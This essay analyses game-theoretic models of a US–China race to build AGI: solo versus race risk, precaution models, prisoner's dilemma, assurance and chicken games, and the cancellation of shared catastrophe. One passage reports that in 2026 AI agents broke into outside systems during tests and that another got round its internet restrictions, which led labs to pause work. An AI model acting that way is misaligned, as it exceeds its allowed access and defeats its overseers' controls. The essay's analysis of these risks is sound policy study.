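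The 15% isn't calculated from these findings. The 38% to 51% is a proportion of researchers, not a direct measure of the risk, and many bad outcomes would fall well short of a loss of control. Still, 15% is a reasonable enough trial value, since it is close to the mean answers in both AI Impacts surveys. But Roussel and colleagues also give a racing state the same level of safety whether its rival is racing or pausing. Competition can't make a racer more careless in their model, so the 15% can't show how much carelessness a race would cause.

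### Two ways a race adds risk

A race can add risk by adding another project. Suppose two states both build AGI, each with an independent 10% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, even if racing makes neither less careful. If the first state to build AGI stops the other from doing so, this extra risk disappears.

A race can also add risk by making developers careless, because precautions take time that a competitor may not think it has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to be first could start a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. The surveys help little in estimating the size of this effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to consider a scenario in which governments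 and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks, but that doesn't show how much the risk would change if one competitor left the race.

### Racing to the precipice

Roussel and colleagues credit the first formal model of this problem to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who published *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0% to 100%. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 100% minus the winner's level of precaution, so a winner that takes 70% precautions runs a 30% risk.

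In this model, full precautions remove all risk, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to take fewer. The solo risk is therefore zero by assumption, and all of r comes from the race.

How far competitors cut their precautions depends partly on what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. Enmity is 0 when a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and 1 when a rival's victory is as bad as disaster. If W is the value of the prize, L is the harm from losing to a rival and D is the harm from losing control, enmity is (W + L)/(W + D). For example, if W = 1, L = 3 and D = 9, enmity is 0.4.

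Suppose full precautions would delay a state by a year, and the leader has a known six-month lead over its only rival. Enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to the rival. If the leader takes 80% precautions, the rival can overtake it by dropping to just under 30%, and it will take that gamble for an almost 30% chance of a victory it can control. The leader can foresee this. It is safe from being overtaken only if it cuts its own precautions to 50%, since the rival would then have to go below zero to win, but this leaves a 50% risk of disaster.

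Now let enmity be 0.4. The leader can take full precautions, because the rival prefers to lose. Overtaking would give it at most a 50% chance of a controlled victory, while the leader's safe victory is worth 60% as much to it as its own. For two teams who know each other's capabilities, the general result is

r = 1 − lead/enmity,

where the lead is a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. The risk is zero once the lead is at least as large as the enmity. A greater fear of catastrophe lowers enmity, so states that dread losing control would race more carefully as well as being readier to hold back.

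This gives Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead some formal support. If full precautions took only the six-month pause he has in mind, a known lead of six months would be enough at any level of enmity, and the two years he hopes for would be more than enough. A two-month lead would leave a 67% risk at an enmity of 1 and a 17% risk at an enmity of 0.4.

The formula also implies, implausibly, that if two teams are exactly level, r is 100% for any enmity above zero, however much both dread disaster. Each can win outright by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until no precautions are left, just as shops selling identical goods can drive prices down to cost. Real projects don't know that skipping one more test will guarantee victory, and this uncertainty should stop them well before they drop all precautions.

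### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that races tend to become more dangerous when the teams know more about capabilities, including their own. The table applies their model to two teams and shows the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range twice as wide as the delay caused by full precautions.

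| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 16% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 19% |

A team that does not know its position in the race cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. It might be far ahead or hopelessly behind, and in either case it would be taking on risk for no benefit. A team that knows it is a little behind also knows roughly how much caution it must give up to win. The leader knows this too, so it cuts its own precautions to stay ahead.

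The zero-risk results depend on the assumption that skill varies a lot between teams. If the range of capabilities is half as wide, teams win more often by being reckless. With an enmity of 1, the risk is then 50% if teams know nothing about capabilities, and 67% if they know only their own or both teams'. Adding a third team also raises the risk, so that with the wider range, three teams that know nothing face a 33% risk, while two face none.

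These results cast some doubt on Kreps's suggestion that governments would be safer if they could see one another's progress. If the states are racing, better information could lead close rivals to take more risks. Her suggestion is more plausible under an agreement, when a government most needs to know whether the other side has started racing.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), using a model in which luck plays a part and the better-placed competitor is more likely, but not certain, to win. In their model, races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes victory very likely. Rivals who discover that they are close take more risks, while those who discover a wide gap can take fewer. The same is true of the formula above, where a known lead larger than the enmity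 removes the risk entirely. The averages in the table don't show this because they combine close races with lopsided ones.

There is therefore no general rule for whether a government should publish its progress. A clear leader might make everybody safer by proving how far ahead it is, unless its rival responds by attacking the project or stealing its work. Two governments that are nearly level might be safer if neither knew it. But governments usually have to decide how much to reveal before they know which of these situations they are in.

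### When a lead or a safety advance goes into speed

In all these models, the leader can use its advantage to take precautions, as Aschenbrenner wants, or to get further ahead. In the Armstrong model, it always takes as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, because winning by a wide margin brings no extra benefit. But a government that wanted an even larger military advantage, or was unsure how large its lead was, would have a reason to keep going at full speed.

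Progress in safety research presents a similar choice. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study how states racing for risky technologies trade safety against speed. If a new technique makes rushing less dangerous, competitors may rush more, just as drivers with better brakes can drive faster.

A small change to the Armstrong model shows that developers' response to a safety improvement can more than cancel its benefit. With enmity at 0.5 and the leader ahead by 40% of the delay that full precautions would cause, the leader takes 80% precautions and the risk is 20%. Suppose researchers then discover a technique that cuts the risk by a fifth at every level of precaution. If developers kept their precautions the same, the risk would fall to 16%.

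But the rival now has more to gain from overtaking. It could win with precautions at 40% and have a 52% chance of keeping control, up from 40% before the discovery. The rival values losing to the leader at only 42% of a victory, so it prefers to overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its precautions to 55%. Even with the new technique, its risk of disaster is then 0.8 × 45%, or 36%, nearly twice what it was before the discovery.

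This does not happen in every race. With an enmity of 1, the rival is already as reckless as it can be and cannot respond by cutting more corners, so the same technique lowers the risk from 60% to 48%. A very large lead would also let the leader keep the benefit. Still, a government that funds safety research to make its own victory safer should ask what its rival will do with the results, particularly if it plans to publish them.

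### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI companies, though not states, already face the choice that the models describe. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the Armstrong model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

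Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work that summer, after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Training would resume only once the company was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a public release planned for October.

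Each company paused without waiting for a treaty or for a rival to stop as well. If a few weeks could decide the race and each company saw defeat as a disaster, stopping alone would have been a serious mistake. Perhaps the companies do not believe a few weeks matter that much. They may also have feared the ordinary consequences of another break-in, such as lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, which fall on the company responsible. The models omit these consequences because they treat disaster as a harm that everybody shares.

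The chief executives of both companies have since called for a slower pace across the industry. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving thinks they exaggerate how much of a coordination problem slowing down is, because a company could simply stop. The summer's events partly support him, since a leading company stopped part of its work alone and survived.

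The pauses are weaker evidence about how a company would behave near the end of a race. They followed failures that outsiders could see, they covered only part of each company's work, and the first lasted only weeks. A system that concealed its misalignment would give no such warning, and executives would feel more pressure to continue if they thought superintelligence was months away.

They are weaker still as evidence about states. When OpenAI pauses, other American companies carry on, and the United States gives up little of its position. A government that stopped all of them would risk much more if its rival didn't show restraint. Domestic competition also makes q harder to interpret. If the United States raced against a restrained China, its companies would still be racing one another, so the solo risk would already include part of the danger counted in the models as the effect of a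 race. A single national project might remove this part, but it would also concentrate the consequences of a mistake in one place.

### What ranges are defensible?

For the solo risk, 1% to 25% is a reasonable range for testing an argument. It covers the middle half of the answers to the December 2024 survey. But those answers are opinions about a related question, and nobody can say how likely the range is to contain the true value of q. With W = 1, the break-even value of D falls from 99 at a 1% risk to 3 at 25%. At any risk in this range, a government would race if it thinks loss of control is less than three times as bad as victory is good, and would hold back if it thinks loss of control is more than 99 times as bad. For governments in between, which include most of those that Papenhausen's argument is meant to persuade, the surveys can't settle whether to race.

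No numerical range for r − q is defensible. The models can produce almost any increment, from nothing for a clear leader to near-certain disaster for rivals who are level and know it, and nobody has measured enmity or the delay that full precautions would cause. It is more certain that r exceeds q, because a second project adds another chance of failure and competition gives both projects a reason to hurry. The increment is probably largest when the rivals are close, and governments tend to cite a small lead as a reason they cannot slow down.

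## Does the risk produce a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken?

A state can use the break-even risk to decide whether to race against a rival that is holding back. But if the rival is racing, a state that holds back will probably end up at the winner's mercy, while joining the race raises the chance of loss of control from q to r. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken depends on how large q is and how much the second racer adds to it.

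Suppose each state decides once whether to race, without seeing the other's choice. A state that races alone finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of doing so. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's table is identical.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| State races | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − r)(W − L)/2 − rD |

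A state that holds back while its rival races loses L if the rival keeps control of its system and suffers D if it doesn't. If both race, the winner keeps control with probability 1 − r, in which case the state is equally likely to gain W or lose L. The winner loses control with probability r, and the state then suffers D whoever finished first.

Against a restrained rival, racing is better only if q is below the break-even risk, W/(W + D). Against a racing rival, the state has to compare conceding defeat with an even chance of victory and a greater chance of catastrophe. This is simplest to work out when defeat is as bad as victory is good (W = L), because the wins and losses then average out to zero and a mutual race is worth −rD. Holding back is better if

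rD > (1 − q)L + qD,

which is the same as

r − q > (1 − q)L/D.

The left side is the risk that the second racer adds. If the second racer adds none, the inequality cannot hold, and racing is the best response to a racing rival no matter how bad loss of control would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result, in which catastrophic harm that falls on everyone cancels out.

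### Four cases

With W = L = 1 and D = 9, the break-even risk is 10%. The table shows what happens above and below that level, with and without a large added risk from the second racer.

| q | r | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Assurance game |
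| 5% | 20% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −1.80 | Chicken |
| 20% | 35% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −3.15 | Restraint is always better |

When both risks are 5%, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (0.50 rather than 0) or races (−0.45 rather than −1.40). The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −0.45, although mutual restraint would have given them 0. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that advocates of racing usually see the contest this way, and illustrates their view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. The paper argues that this view understates the dangers of racing. Preventive war, misuse of AGI and takeover by a misaligned system rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the rest. In the matrix, any such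 harm that fell on both states would have the same effect as a higher q or r.

When both risks are 20%, racing alone is worth −1.00, so neither state wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the rival is racing, joining in (−1.80) is still better than conceding (−2.60). This is the assurance game, or trust dilemma, that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The game is chicken when a lone project would be fairly safe but a race would not. With q at 5% and r at 20%, each state would like to race alone, but would rather lose to a careful rival (−1.40) than join a reckless race (−1.80). At this q, yielding is better than joining the race only if r exceeds 15.6%. If q is 20% and r is 35%, each state should hold back whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement.

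The 1% to 25% range for the solo risk includes values above and below 10%, and no range for r − q is defensible. So with these payoffs, the evidence doesn't rule out any of the four games.

The fear of losing has no effect on the break-even risk, but it affects whether a state should concede. If L is 3 instead of 1, the chicken case becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because a state now loses 3.30 by conceding and only 2.60 in a mutual race. The case where restraint was always better becomes an assurance game. A government that dreads a rival's victory therefore has a stronger reason to match a rival that is racing.

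### Where the added risk comes from

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen models a race in which only the winner's control of its system matters and the winner is equally careful with or without a competitor. That makes r equal to q, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the break-even risk, an assurance game above it, and never chicken. Papenhausen added in a reply to a commenter that if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause a disaster, restraint might be the only equilibrium over a wide range of high risks.

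The matrix shows how wide that range could be. Suppose both states finish their projects, and each has an independent chance q of losing control of its project. The second project then adds q(1 − q) to the risk. If W = L, a state should yield to a racing rival once q is above L/D, which is 11.1% when L = 1 and D = 9. With these values, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10% and an assurance game when q is between 10% and 11.1%. Above 11.1%, neither state should race, whatever the other does.

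Under these assumptions, the contest is chicken only if competition makes developers more careless than they would be alone; the existence of a second project isn't enough. *Racing to the Precipice* models an extreme case, with no risk for a developer working alone and a high risk when close rivals race. Anyone who thinks the contest is chicken is therefore making a claim about how developers behave under pressure, as well as about how hard AGI is to control.

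### Reassurance and commitment

A state rarely knows for certain what its rival is doing. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. In the assurance game above, where both risks are 20%, holding back has the higher average payoff if p is more than 44%. The chicken example happens to have the same threshold, but there racing has the higher average payoff if p is more than 44%.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is holding back, and new inspections raise that to 60%. The increase would lead the government to stop racing in the assurance game but to start racing in chicken.

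Reassurance is therefore valuable in an assurance game, but a state needs less of it the further the risk is above the break-even level. With q = r and W = L, a state should hold back if the probability p that its rival is also holding back is at least (1 − q)L/(qD). If both risks are 50%, an 11% chance is enough. If they are 12%, the state needs to be about 81% confident. Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections need not be perfect therefore holds when the danger is severe. Near the break-even risk, each state would prefer mutual restraint but would need strong evidence before relying on it.

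Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment, which changes a state's payoffs, from verification, which leaves payoffs alone and lets each state see what the other is doing. A public promise, for example, is a commitment if breaking it would make a government look dishonest. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change payoffs when survival is at stake, so they hope to rely on verification. Verification can be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 0.50 by racing, so an agreement would need a penalty worth more than half a solo victory.

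They also suggest that two states might need little verification if each could show that it was rational, since neither would have a reason to cheat. But a mutual race is another equilibrium of the assurance game. A rational state will race if it expects its rival to race, and showing that it is rational doesn't show what it expects.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable. A tour of a missile factory, for example, might reveal how to destroy it. Katzke and Futerman expect AI in general to be a bad candidate for such controls, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about ASI, because states could keep its training clusters away from the computers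 that run military AI, so inspectors would not need to see those computers.

In chicken, a state gains by showing that it can't turn back. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window leaves the oncoming driver to choose between swerving and crashing. A government might commit itself in a similar way by passing a law that requires it to race, or by staking its reputation on finishing first. The commitment has to be visible, because a rival can't yield to something it doesn't know about. It also has to come before the rival commits itself, or both states end up in the race they wanted to avoid.

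If neither state can commit first, each has to guess whether the other will race. In one equilibrium of the chicken example, each state races with a probability of 56%, so both race 31% of the time.

The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. In chicken, such a declaration might persuade a rival to give up if the rival believed it. In an assurance game, it would give the rival a reason to race, so a government that mistook an assurance game for chicken could cause the race it hoped to discourage.

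### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One country gets there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff of B from adopting the technology later. The gap A − B corresponds to W + L in the matrix above.

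If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If one or both accelerate, each country loses c, which represents the danger of an uncontrolled system and other harms, such as misuse and war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is smaller than this, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, cooperation at the baseline pace becomes an equilibrium, though mutual acceleration remains one. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 20%, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 before subtracting c.

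| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerating alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| At baseline while the rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerating | 5 | 2 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. When c is 4, a country does better by matching its rival's choice. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game.

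In both columns, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 2.4 by accelerating as well. The size of c does not affect this gain, because the rival's acceleration already imposes c in full and a second accelerating country adds nothing to it. Given the assumptions that x is below 50% and A is above B, yielding is therefore never worthwhile, and chicken cannot arise for any positive c.

The model's appendix treats chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but this follows from assuming that the shared cost, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, the second country would have to add more than 2.4 to the shared cost to change the game. If c starts at 1, the contest then becomes chicken. If c starts at 4, neither country has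 a reason to accelerate, even if its rival does.

The model also assumes that both countries continue towards AGI even when they cooperate, and that one of them is certain to build it. It therefore fits an agreement on safety standards better than a moratorium. Such an agreement would leave each country with an even chance of coming first.

### When the race lasts for years

Governments can revise their decisions as the technology develops. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, and Abraham and colleagues extend their own model similarly. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect interim returns from less advanced AI and play again.

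Suppose first that each country must keep the pace it chose at the outset. With c = 1, accelerating alone yields 1.4 more than cooperating when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before then. Cooperation holds if the baseline pace yields at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone, because over nine rounds that makes up for the 1.4.

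But interim returns could just as easily favour acceleration. With c = 4, cooperation is an equilibrium of the single-round game, but a country that could earn an extra 0.2 per round by accelerating alone would do so, because over nine rounds it would gain 1.8, more than the 1.6 it expects to lose when AGI arrives. Ordinary commercial success could therefore undermine an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise sustain.

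If countries can react to each other, they can punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called grim trigger, in which both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats has better odds of coming first for only one round, but it faces the higher risk of catastrophe until AGI arrives.

If interim returns are the same at either pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, c needs to exceed only 0.24 for cooperation to last, instead of 2.4. Countries that would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once can therefore sustain a stable agreement. With c = 1, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 42%.

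A round in this calculation is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Better inspections would shorten it, leaving a cheat less time to reach AGI unopposed. Faster AI progress would let a cheat get further in that time, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout. An agreement might be safe while AGI is distant but fail once a few months of secret work would be enough to build it.

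Cooperation might even fail before then. Abraham and colleagues keep the probability of AGI constant, but it could rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries could foresee the round in which the agreement would break down, neither could deter cheating in the round before by threatening to accelerate, since both would accelerate anyway. Each would then cheat one round earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to the round before that.

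Grim trigger also requires a believable threat of retaliation. The threat is believable in RAND's basic model, where accelerating is always the best response to an accelerating rival. In the chicken example, though, a state that retaliated by racing would get −1.80, compared with −1.40 for holding back. A potential cheat may guess that its rival won't retaliate, so an agreement would need some other punishment, such as sanctions or cuts to the cheat's chip supply.

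### When the rivals are unequal

RAND's model assumes that both countries face the same payoffs and perceive the same risks. Abraham and colleagues note that this may not be true, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China might value a solo victory less. With W = 0.3 and D = 9, its break-even risk would be 3.2%. If the risk were 5% whether one state raced or both did, China would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But an American government with W = 1 would race whatever China did, and that would be enough to make racing China's best response, because China's expected loss would be about 0.78 in a mutual race and 1.40 if it conceded.

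A lead can have a similar effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions the possibility of deadlock, in which a state favoured to win prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Suppose W = L = 1, D = 9, both risks are 5%, and the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first. A mutual race is worth 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.45 = 0.12 to the leader and mutual restraint is worth 0, so the leader has no reason to sign a treaty unless the other state offers something in return.

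In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues model a race between unequal states. The 15% risk they attach to racing applies only if a racing state finishes first. Racing gives a state extra speed, but luck and a lead in capability also affect who finishes first. A parameter they call technological uncertainty determines how much luck matters. They value a safe win at 1 and, when the winner takes everything, a safe loss at 0.

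If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. With uncertainty at 0.1, a state that races alone finishes first 82% of the time. After allowing for the 15% risk, its chance of a safe win rises to 69.5%, but it also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is therefore worse than pausing if catastrophe is more than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, and in that case a mutual pause is stable.

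Catastrophe must be much worse for a state to pause while its rival races. Pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%, but lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%. It is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is more than 8.86 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible results "worlds". For level states, a catastrophe cost below 1.59 leads to Preemption, in which both race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in the world of Trust, which is an assurance game. Above 8.86 they reach Safe Harmony, in which each would pause even if the other did not. The thresholds depend heavily on the other settings, as their formulas show:

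| Setting, with level states | A mutual pause is stable above | A state pauses alone above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes everything, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.3, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

More uncertainty favours pausing because racing improves the odds less. Roussel and colleagues describe this parameter as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. A government that doubted whether ASI could be built would need a different calculation, since a race might end with no winner.

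The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of 0.2, slightly more than the speed it would lose by pausing. If both states pause, the leader finishes first 88% of the time. If only the other state races, the leader still finishes first 62% of the time, so it can pause and still be the more likely winner. But the laggard can raise its chance of finishing first from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

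When catastrophe is between 1.35 and 3.56 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Below 1.35 both race, and above 3.56 both pause. In Subversion, as in chicken, one state yields, but a show of resolve doesn't decide which. The leader yields because it still expects to win. The risk of catastrophe is about 5.7% when only the leader pauses, compared with 15% when both race.

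In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, as players do in a repeated game. The game was simplified, and a government would have more advisers and more to lose, but the results suggest that a laggard's temptation to develop unsafely exists outside the formal models too.

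*The Selfish Moratorium*, a KU Leuven Chair Ethics and AI essay about the model, says the model demonstrates that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest under some conditions, contrary to what critics of a moratorium often assume. The essay does not treat the model as a prediction that states will agree to stop.

Even this depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". A state that pauses in the model can still finish first, so pausing is closer to careful development than to stopping. If two evenly matched states both pause, each keeps a 50% chance of building a safe ASI, which makes a mutual pause attractive and helps explain why the threshold is as low as 1.59. If restraint were instead worth 0, as in the matrix above, and a lone racer were certain to finish first, racing alone at a 15% risk would be worthwhile until catastrophe was 5.67 times as bad as victory was good.

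The effect on unilateral pauses would be greater still. If a paused state had truly stopped, it would have no chance of beating a racing rival, and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15% whether it raced or not. So racing would be the better choice, however bad a catastrophe would be. The threshold of 8.86 would disappear, and so would Subversion, because the leader would no longer expect to win without racing.

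## If a rival will build it anyway, does the risk still deter?

Suppose a government believes that its rival will build AGI, and may lose control of it, even if the government itself stops. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe would not affect this government's decision, so even the prospect of extinction would not slow the race.

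### How the catastrophe cancels

In Tan's model, two states are able to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The state that deploys is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost. It then gains the prize, W, with probability 1 − q, or loses control and suffers D with probability q. Leading is therefore worth

(1 − q)W − qD − investment cost.

Tan lets the follower keep a share of the prize but expects that share to be close to zero. With no share, the follower gains nothing if the leader succeeds, but it suffers as much as the leader if the leader loses control. It also invests nothing, so following is worth −qD.

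A state prefers leading if leading is worth more than following. Since −qD appears on both sides of that comparison, it drops out, which leaves

(1 − q)W > investment cost.

If a rival will build AGI anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, the state faces the same risk whether it leads or follows. However much it fears a catastrophe, that fear gives it no reason to prefer following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

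For example, suppose the system has a 20% chance of being misaligned (q = 20%), the investment cost is 1, and D is 100. If the prize is 10, leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and following is worth −20. The state therefore deploys, although it expects to lose 13 and would have lost nothing if neither state had built AGI.

At these values, a state prefers leading once the prize exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. But leading is worth more than zero only if the prize exceeds 21/0.8, or 26.25, the survival threshold. The survival threshold is the earlier break-even condition solved for W instead of q, with the investment cost added. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where each state would deploy at an expected loss to stop the other from deploying first.

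If D doubles to 200, the survival threshold rises to 51.25, but the preemption threshold stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region. States deploy under the same conditions as before, but more of those deployments are bad bets.

Tan's algebra contains two slips, neither of which affects the cancellation. He states that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold grows with D, but the subtraction should be the other way around: the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold grows from 25 to 50 in the example. He also gives a minimum value of D for the suicide region to exist, but when the follower gets no share, any D above zero is enough. His minimum is actually the value D must exceed for a particular prize to lie below the survival threshold, which is 35 for a prize of 10.

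Tan's numbers may understate the pressure to deploy. He describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but in his model the follower loses nothing if the leader keeps control, which amounts to setting L at 0. If L were 1, the preemption threshold would fall from 1.25 to 0.25.

### Nuclear deterrence and warning shots

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. Waiting is worth about zero, and only a failed first strike brings on D, so D doesn't cancel out when the two options are compared. With an 80% chance of disarming the enemy and the same costs as before, a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 26.25, or 51.25 if D doubles. If the enemy has hidden its weapons so well that a strike has only a 10% chance of success, victory must be worth more than 910, even with D at its original value.

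Much of this contrast comes from Tan's assumptions about the rival. In his nuclear example, a state that waits faces a rival that also waits, but in his AGI example the rival deploys. A government certain of an imminent nuclear attack could not preserve peace by waiting either. Still, nuclear states can give each other a reason to wait by threatening to retaliate. Tan reasonably argues that a state without AGI might be unable to retaliate against one with it, so any threat would have to work before the rival finished its system.

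The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an article for general readers, makes the stronger claim that it is rational to ignore the risk, because all rivals share it but only the winner gets the prize. That follows only if a state cannot affect what its rival does or how dangerous the rival's system is.

Tan applies the same reasoning to warning shots, meaning limited disasters that some people expect to frighten governments into cooperating. His examples include a trading system that causes a financial crash and a system that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. He thinks such a disaster would mainly persuade governments that D is larger than they thought, which wouldn't change the preemption threshold.

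A warning shot could also persuade them that q is larger. This would raise the preemption threshold, but only slightly, because a riskier system is less likely to deliver the prize. If q rises from 20% to 50%, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2, while the survival threshold rises from 26.25 to 102.

Tan expects a warning shot to work only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, either by sharing the prize or by imposing a penalty that falls on the deployer alone. Under his penalty scheme, a developer would post collateral in advance and lose it by deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, a penalty of 200 for a misaligned system would raise the preemption threshold to 51.25. At that point, a planner who counted both states' losses would also be willing to deploy.

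He concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller amount would still discourage some deployments. It is also unclear who could make a superpower pay. But loss of control might not harm both sides equally. If the harm were 110 for the builder and 100 for its rival, the threshold would rise to 3.75 without any penalty.

As evidence for his model, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of disaster, but governments that didn't believe the warnings would have done the same. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were modest warning shots, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work afterwards without the kind of penalty Tan describes. However, pauses by companies are weak evidence of how a state would react.

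### When a state's choice changes the risk

D cancels because Tan's state faces the same 20% risk whether it leads or follows. If its choice affects the risk, D matters in proportion to the difference. The state should then deploy only if

(1 − q)W > investment cost + (q − risk if it waits) × D.

The table applies this rule to the example, where the risk is 20% if the state deploys. The last two columns show how large the prize must be before the state prefers to deploy.

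| Assumption about the rival | Risk if the state waits | Threshold, D = 100 | Threshold, D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to deploy now, equally safe | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% chance of holding back | 18% | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Certain to deploy, but a year later | 14.5% | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| Certain to deploy, but half as risky | 10% | 13.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% chance of holding back | 10% | 13.75 | 26.25 |
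| Certain to hold back | 0% | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Tan's result is therefore one extreme of a range. D has no effect if the rival is certain to deploy now, and has its full effect if the rival is certain to hold back. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the preemption threshold.

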